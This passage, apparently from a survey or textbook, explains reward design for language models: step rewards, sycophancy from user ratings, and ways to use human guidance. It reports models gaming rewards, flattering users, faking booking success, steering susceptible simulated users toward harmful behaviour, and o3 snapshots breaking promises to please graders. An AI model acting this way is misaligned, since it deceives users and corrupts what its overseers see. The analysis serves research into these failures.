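*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step by how much it changes the chance that a second model, called the prover, will reach the right answer. If the prover would succeed 30% of the time before the step and 50% after it, the reward is 0.2. A step that only restates the problem gets roughly zero because it barely changes the prover's chance of success.

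The prover has to be a different model because standard algorithms already credit each step with its effect on the trained model's own chance of success. It also has to be moderately capable. A very strong prover can recover from almost any bad step, and a very weak one fails even after a good step, so a single step barely changes either prover's chance of success.

One way to make a suitable prover is to give the model several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after a good step and 2% of the time after a poor one. The gap between the two success rates is 8 percentage points with one attempt and about 27 with four, but practically zero with a thousand.

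Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding rewards for progress raised accuracy by roughly 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and training took about a fifth or a sixth as much data to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though they soon outperformed it during training.

The gain depended on rewarding each step for how much it changed the prover's chance of success. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance itself, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and settled on poor solutions. Under that reward, if the prover can solve a problem 80% of the time, any harmless first step earns 0.8.

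Each step gets credit only for its own change and not for later ones, so the changes don't telescope, and the model can lose reward for a step that works for it but not for the prover. Setlur and colleagues' theoretical analysis therefore favours provers whose assessments of steps don't differ too much from the trained model's.

### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

A single mistake can ruin a solution however good the other steps are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the lowest step score as the return for the whole solution. In the earlier example, the padded solution and the five-step solution both get 0.9. To produce this return in a standard algorithm that adds rewards, the method weights the lowest score close to 1 and the others close to 0.

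They trained their reward model on the labels from Lightman and colleagues. With ordinary sums, training collapsed at step 25 (here a step is one update of the language model). The reward model gave high scores to introductory remarks about how to approach a problem, so the language model learned to write those and never solve anything. Scoring by the weakest step kept training stable for much longer. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

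| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards only | Answer checks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step rewards only, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, the same as with answer checks. In the "both" column, the trainers checked answers to only about 800 of 8,000 problems. Nearly all of the five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly across the tests, which makes the benefit of combining the rewards more believable. On one of the tests, models trained with step rewards needed only about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of models trained with answer checks.

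Without answer checks, the model eventually exploited this method too. By update 270 it was writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scores only the text so far, so it gave a polite opening a high score even when no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step rewards alone.

Answer checks can also reward poor solutions. In a run that combined them with doubled step rewards, some very long and repetitive solutions got full marks because they ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

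### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned step rewards

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using simple rules that rewarded correct answers and reasoning in the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning, either for outcomes or for intermediate steps, because it had found that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated training.

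*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats two further reasons from DeepSeek's report. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The journal version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human labelling. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason without step rewards when a program can check its answers, but weaker evidence that step rewards can't help, since DeepSeek's experience with them was from early in the project.

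R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. This reward can't exceed 1, so unlike a sum of step scores, it doesn't keep growing as the model writes more.

DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward and found that it caused "a slight degradation" in performance. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. A potential-based reward would have left the best policy unchanged, but DeepSeek wanted a policy that reasoned more readably. Readable reasoning was part of the task objective, so the drop in accuracy resulted from pursuing a second goal, not from faulty shaping.

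DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions. In the last stage of training, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Step rewards in 2026

Papers from 2026 use several kinds of step reward, often with a check on the final result. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three common sources of step labels: people, sampled continuations like those of Gao and colleagues, and automated judges. *LeanPRM* (2026) adds Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

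*SAGE* (2026) includes a comparison method that needs no step labels. The method learns a step reward by treating every partial solution from a successful attempt as a good example and every one from a failed attempt as a bad example, then adds this reward to the outcome reward. However, it also counts useless steps as good when the attempt happened to succeed.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that learned step rewards can be gamed much as learned outcome rewards can. It replaces them with programmed checks based on the kind of input and output each operation should have. These checks need no labels, but they suit only tasks that a designer can break into well-defined operations.

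*P2S* (2026) takes a weighted average of step scores in which later steps count more, so that a model can explore or correct itself early on without losing much reward. Padding can still raise an average, though not without limit. If a model adds twenty trivial steps that score 0.9 to five real steps that score 0.7, the plain average rises from 0.7 to 0.86. Giving later steps more weight would raise it further if the trivial steps came at the end.

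Trainers also use rewards to shorten reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes penalties for individual steps and a method called ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers longer than a limit that changes during training. Such a limit removes the incentive to pad answers, but it also changes the goal for problems that need longer solutions.

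Some attempts at step rewards have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways to divide reasoning into steps and score them, including language-model judges and fixed rules. None helped on either of the two datasets, with any of the three model sizes. Scores that were plausible for one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, didn't carry over to another, such as logic.

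Step rewards are even harder to define for agents that search for information, because a search query isn't correct or incorrect in the way a line of algebra is. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a medical search agent with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A judge scores each step on the relevant criteria, which cover asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. The method then compares each step's score with those of other steps in similar situations, so an ordinary step gains nothing. Doctors may care how an agent reached its advice as well as whether the advice was right, in which case the rubric describes part of the goal itself.

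The judges may disagree about what a good step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a search agent and had stronger models audit the labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough, but it suggests the labels were least reliable where checking the final answer gives the least guidance.

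## User ratings and style rewards in deployed chatbots

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, and a good reply also has to be safe, useful and pleasant to read. Developers therefore combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the rewards used to train ChatGPT, which cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these rewards shape how the chatbot behaves.

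### How an added signal changes the influence of the others

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply points out the flaw, and scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of $w$, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 + 0.4w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.9w$$

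The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.6. At 0.5, the honest reply scores 1.00 and the flattering one 0.95, while at 0.7 they score 1.08 and 1.13. The developer hasn't changed the quality score or its weight, but quality no longer determines which reply the model learns to give.

The threshold of 0.6 is the gap in quality (0.3) divided by the gap in approval (0.5), so the effect of an approval weight depends on how far apart the replies score on each signal. If the quality scores were 0.80 and 0.75 instead, any approval weight above 0.1 would favour flattery.

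Reward changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose that approval has a weight of 0.5, and that another team wants to reward warmth with a weight of 0.2. The flattering reply scores 0.3 higher on warmth. The honest reply leads by 0.05 with approval alone and by 0.24 with warmth alone, but it trails by 0.01 with both. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply here, because a score for the finished reply never cancels out.

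### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, telling them what they wanted to hear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the chatbot told one user there was potential in a "soggy cereal cafe", which the user had suggested as a joke. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

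The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal had likely made the sycophancy worse, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Memory also seemed to worsen it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

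This account fits the arithmetic above, but it gives no weights and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same information that the new reward used. A model that had only become better at winning approval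 would therefore pass such a test whether or not its advice had improved. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal testing, but they differ on how much warning OpenAI seems to have had. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

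In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This may not be enough if the company measures satisfaction by return visits, since people had returned to HH more often. The rollback didn't remove all of the sycophancy. It restored a version from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases are poor evidence about the April update, which was the default for only a few days.

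### Whether ratings create flattery or amplify it

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They assume that training raises reward as far as it can while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The probability of a reply $y$ after training is then

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

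where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose that a model starts out flattering the owner of the flawed business plan 20% of the time, and that $\beta$ is 20. With an approval weight of 0.5, training cuts flattery to about 8%. With a weight of 0.7, it doubles it to about 40%. The two totals differ by only 0.05 in each case, but strong training turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

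Shapira and colleagues also tested whether publicly available reward models give higher rewards for agreeing with users than for correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, taking more samples increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

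Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because she may hold the mistaken belief that the reply should correct. A user who clicks thumbs-up is rating a reply to her own prompt.

Models may also be sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed early evidence. One study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt failed to reproduce this on OpenAI's models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared training stages more systematically. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The tests checked whether the models gave up a correct answer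 under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image.

Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. One of the larger increases came later, in a final stage that used automatically checked rewards, when the share of OLMo 3's replies that echoed the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

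These results are a good reason not to blame all sycophancy on raters. But the models had learned from stored pairs of better and worse replies, and the study didn't test a reward based on live users' clicks. GPT-4o had also been through the earlier stages of training before April 2025, so those stages can't easily explain why one update made it noticeably more sycophantic. It seems likely that earlier training supplies much of the flattery and that a badly weighted reward can then amplify it.

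### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In a Meta experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the prediction had in the reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

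| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues write in the introduction that helpfulness and safety held up, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so no reply was scored with a weighted sum like the one for the business plan. Training for hearts still left less room for improving helpfulness, because the researchers limited how far training could move the model.

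The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart as a friendly end to a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, and the reward model learned this association. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every reply, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

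Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to keep using the chatbot. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of a new user still being active in the second week. But this correlation existed before anyone trained a chatbot to get hearts, and it could easily disappear if a chatbot ends conversations early.

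Ratings may be safer where users soon find out whether a reply worked. The company Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after this training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

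Composer also found two ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

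Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users, because they are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, which a programmer can run within minutes. Someone with a flawed business plan may take months to discover that the chatbot's praise was wrong, and will have clicked thumbs-up long before then. Even at Cursor, the company discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring.

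### A reward for sounding nerdy

Developers also reward style directly. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward for following them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, mostly in metaphors, to this reward. After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers seemed too small to worry about until GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious.

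The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses. To find out why, OpenAI compared replies to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score replies with these words higher.

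Wanting a playful chatbot is reasonable, and a reward for playfulness can be part of the task objective, as DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language was. But this reward measured playfulness badly. The chatbot could easily look playful by putting a creature in a metaphor, and the reward didn't fall when every other reply had one.

The remaining third of the mentions appeared in replies to users who had not chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that the words became more frequent during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. The same model writes both kinds of reply, so a change that raises the chance of "goblin" in one setting can raise it in others. OpenAI also reused some of the model's replies as examples for later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions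 of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to avoid them. Removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, or fix the text that the model has already generated for training later models.

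The evidence that the reward originally caused the habit is fairly strong, because the comparisons used replies to the same tasks. The evidence for how the habit spread is more circumstantial, and OpenAI says only that it "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

### Users whom a chatbot can manipulate

Mentions of goblins could spread to other settings because few people objected to an occasional one. If most users penalise a behaviour, a model may learn to use it only with those who don't. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

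In one of their settings, Williams and colleagues had the chatbot act as a therapist for users with problems such as drinking, gambling or violence. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a few did so when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see a short note about each user's history and character, and for these susceptible users the note implied that they were gullible or depended on the therapist. In each round of training, the researchers collected conversations, then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

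When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible. Targeting raises the average rating. Suppose a good rating is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and 2% of users want encouragement while the rest want honest advice. A model that is always honest averages 0.98, one that always encourages averages 0.02, and only one that tells the two groups apart can average 1.

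In another setting, a chatbot was asked to book tickets. The booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues described the same incentive to hide failures in software installation, but in the booking case the chatbot made an explicitly false claim.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the remaining differences disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task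 the chatbot switched from lying to trying to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, so their experiments can't show how many real people would do the same. They also used small models, of up to 27 billion parameters, and short conversations. But the experiments do show that the problem can arise even when susceptible users are rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's own estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI caught the problem with the April update within days because the update flattered everybody, including people who disliked flattery and complained. A chatbot that flattered only the people who enjoyed it would attract far fewer complaints.

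The models' written reasoning was little help in detecting harmful replies either. When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model reason before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

### Learning a habit or pleasing the grader

A model rewarded for mentioning goblins may simply pick up the habit, or it may learn to work out what its grader, the process that scores its replies, rewards and then produce that. Both models behave the same way while the grader rewards goblins. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

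The researchers take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then write code. If $R$ is the share of programs that use the first style, the measure is

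$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

If the two rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that writes loops out of habit uses the same style in both cases, so its gap is zero. A model that serves its users has a negative gap, and one that seeks reward has a positive gap. The documents have to give users the opposite preference to the grader's, because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The preferences appear in training documents rather than in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or realise it was being tested.

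To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified all three correctly on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version hadn't learned its role well. That is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the test detects a tendency to please users. The test also gave the expected result for a model that another group had trained to exploit its rewards. That model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

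They then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

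| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from 16 to 78 points, and a second task involving falsifying records gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that later snapshots had simply absorbed the documents better, and found none that accounted for the change. In a shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they also describe a late snapshot that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray line about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

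These findings don't directly apply to a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The o3 snapshots were trained with rewards for completing tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They suggest that the same model might think about graders when it writes code but follow habits about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation. The goblins look more like a habit, since they appeared in settings where they weren't rewarded.

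The difference affects what a developer should do next. If the behaviour is a habit, it makes sense to remove the reward and train on better examples, as OpenAI did with the goblins. A reward-seeking model might learn from a new penalty for flattery only that this grader penalises it. The model would then do well on sycophancy tests that it recognised, and could go back to flattering users who reward it.

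## Ways to use human guidance without replacing the goal

When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's reward, approval became part of what the model maximised. Designers have three main ways to get help from people while keeping the goal they started with. They can let people influence which actions the agent tries and leave the reward alone. They can have the agent treat its written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. Or they can keep checking the reward against people's judgements or a separate measure of success, and correct it when the two disagree. Each approach relies on something already being right, so each misses different faults:

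| Strategy | What it relies on | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the agent's choices | The task reward | A task reward that favours the wrong behaviour |
| Treat the written reward as evidence | Assumptions about how the designer chose it | Faults that already showed in the designer's own tests |
| Test and correct the reward | The rankings, marks or measure that serve as the standard | Errors in that standard, and behaviour that nobody tested |

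### Guiding the agent's choices

A trainer whose feedback goes into the reward has to consider how it adds up over several actions. Cederborg and colleagues point out that if an agent gets into trouble and then acts sensibly to limit the damage, the trainer must punish the mistake more than she praises the recovery, or the agent gains by getting into trouble. Judging whether each action was right is easier than balancing these amounts.

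In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced the algorithm that Cederborg and colleagues later tried with human teachers in Pac-Man. It uses such labels only to choose actions, by multiplying two probabilities for each action $a$:

$$P(a) \propto P_q(a)\,P_c(a) \qquad P_q(a) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

$P_q$ comes from Q-learning and favours actions with high learned values, especially when the temperature $\tau$ is low. $P_c$ is the probability that the action is right. The algorithm calculates it from the teacher's labels with the formula from the Pac-Man study, in which $C$ is the chance that any one label is correct. When $C$ is 0.5 the labels carry no information, and when it is 1 the algorithm treats every label as correct.

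Suppose the robot in the corridor is on B and has learned nothing yet, so Q-learning gives left and right a probability of 50% each. The trainer has marked going right as correct twice and going left as wrong once. With $C = 0.7$, $P_c$ is 0.84 for right and 0.3 for left, so the robot goes right 74% of the time.

Counting labels still turns them into values, as a reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper was published, objected. But the agent never adds these values up over time, so a trainer who praises steps in both directions can't create a reward loop. Griffith and colleagues report that the method works well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback, though in their tests the feedback came from a program rather than a person.

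Mistaken labels can still control what the agent does. Suppose a confused trainer labels going left "correct" five times and going right "wrong" five times. Q-learning eventually learns that going right from B is worth 9 and going left 7.29. With $\tau = 1.5$, the setting Cederborg and colleagues used, the robot nevertheless goes left about 96% of the time. The formula treats the labels as independent, although, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, a person who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again. Because the labels haven't changed the reward, the designer can correct the behavior by giving the learned values more influence. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.3 makes the robot go right 81% of the time.

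Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, conjectured that an agent should keep human feedback separate from the task's reward, but they hadn't tested the idea. Knox and Stone later compared several ways of combining the two. Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that a TAMER model expects from the trainer. A designer can add it to the reward, which becomes $R + \beta H$. Or the designer can leave the reward alone and have the agent pick the action with the highest

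$$Q(s,a) + \beta H(s,a)$$

Biasing the agent's choice of action worked better than adding the trainer's feedback to the reward. This fits the earlier results on loops of praise. With biasing, the agent uses the trainer's feedback once per decision and gains nothing by prolonging the task.

With either method, the designer can fade out the guidance by reducing $\beta$ towards zero during training. Knox lists gradually removing a shaping reward among the methods that are safe under some assumptions. In the four-state chain with γ = 0.999, for example, walking to the goal becomes the best policy again once the bonus for forward moves falls from 3 to below about 2.2.

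But the agent must still be exploring by then. An agent that has learned to shuttle may rarely reach the goal, so it has little chance to learn that shuttling is no longer worthwhile. Habits can also outlast the reward that produced them, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did.

None of these methods can fix a bad task reward. If a car earns more reward for crashing than for staying parked, a trainer can keep it from crashing only while her guidance still affects what it does.

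### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually choose a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only dirt and grass, and her reward works well on maps with only those two terrains. Then the robot comes across lava, which she never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

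Inverse reward design treats the written reward $\tilde r$ as the choice of a fallible designer who wanted good behaviour in her training environment $M$. If $r^*$ is the reward that captures what she really wants, the probability that she writes $\tilde r$ is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi)]}$$

Here $\xi$ is the route a robot takes in $M$ when it follows $\tilde r$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote:

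$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[r^*(\xi)]}}{Z(r^*)}\,P(r^*)$$

$P(r^*)$ is the robot's prior probability for $r^*$. $Z(r^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which stops the robot from favouring an $r^*$ merely because it scores everything highly. The reasoning is the same as for the owner who switched off her robot near the rug, except that here the person chooses a whole reward function.

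The training maps had no lava, so rewards that penalised, ignored or favoured it would all have produced the same routes. All three explain the designer's choice equally well, so although the robot learns a good deal about grass from that choice, it can't learn whether to avoid lava.

The robot still has to decide where to go. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to its total reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to entering lava being worth −10, 0 or 10.

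| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximised average reward would drive into the lava despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The drawback is that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

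In the grid world, where lava covered 5% of the test maps, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed during training, but some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to these squares, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

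In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and had no category for lava. It still avoided lava when its reward depended directly on the measurements. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, probably because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary and moving it can change which option looks safest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's typical behaviour in training. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

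Inverse reward design depends heavily on the assumption that the designer's reward worked reasonably well where she tested it and that her mistakes were random. But Booth and colleagues' participants often made systematic mistakes, and one wrote a reward whose best policy was to drink forever. A robot that applied the method to this reward would treat endless drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted, and a higher $\beta$ would make the robot more confident in that inference.

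Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test the method with human designers. They also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem many times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the same assumption about the designer but also has her choose between reward functions, which can resolve uncertainty left by her first choice. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other ways to plan cautiously, such as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the possible reward functions.

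### Testing a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can check a reward before training an agent on it. Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares a person's ranking of some runs or policies with the ranking by return:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

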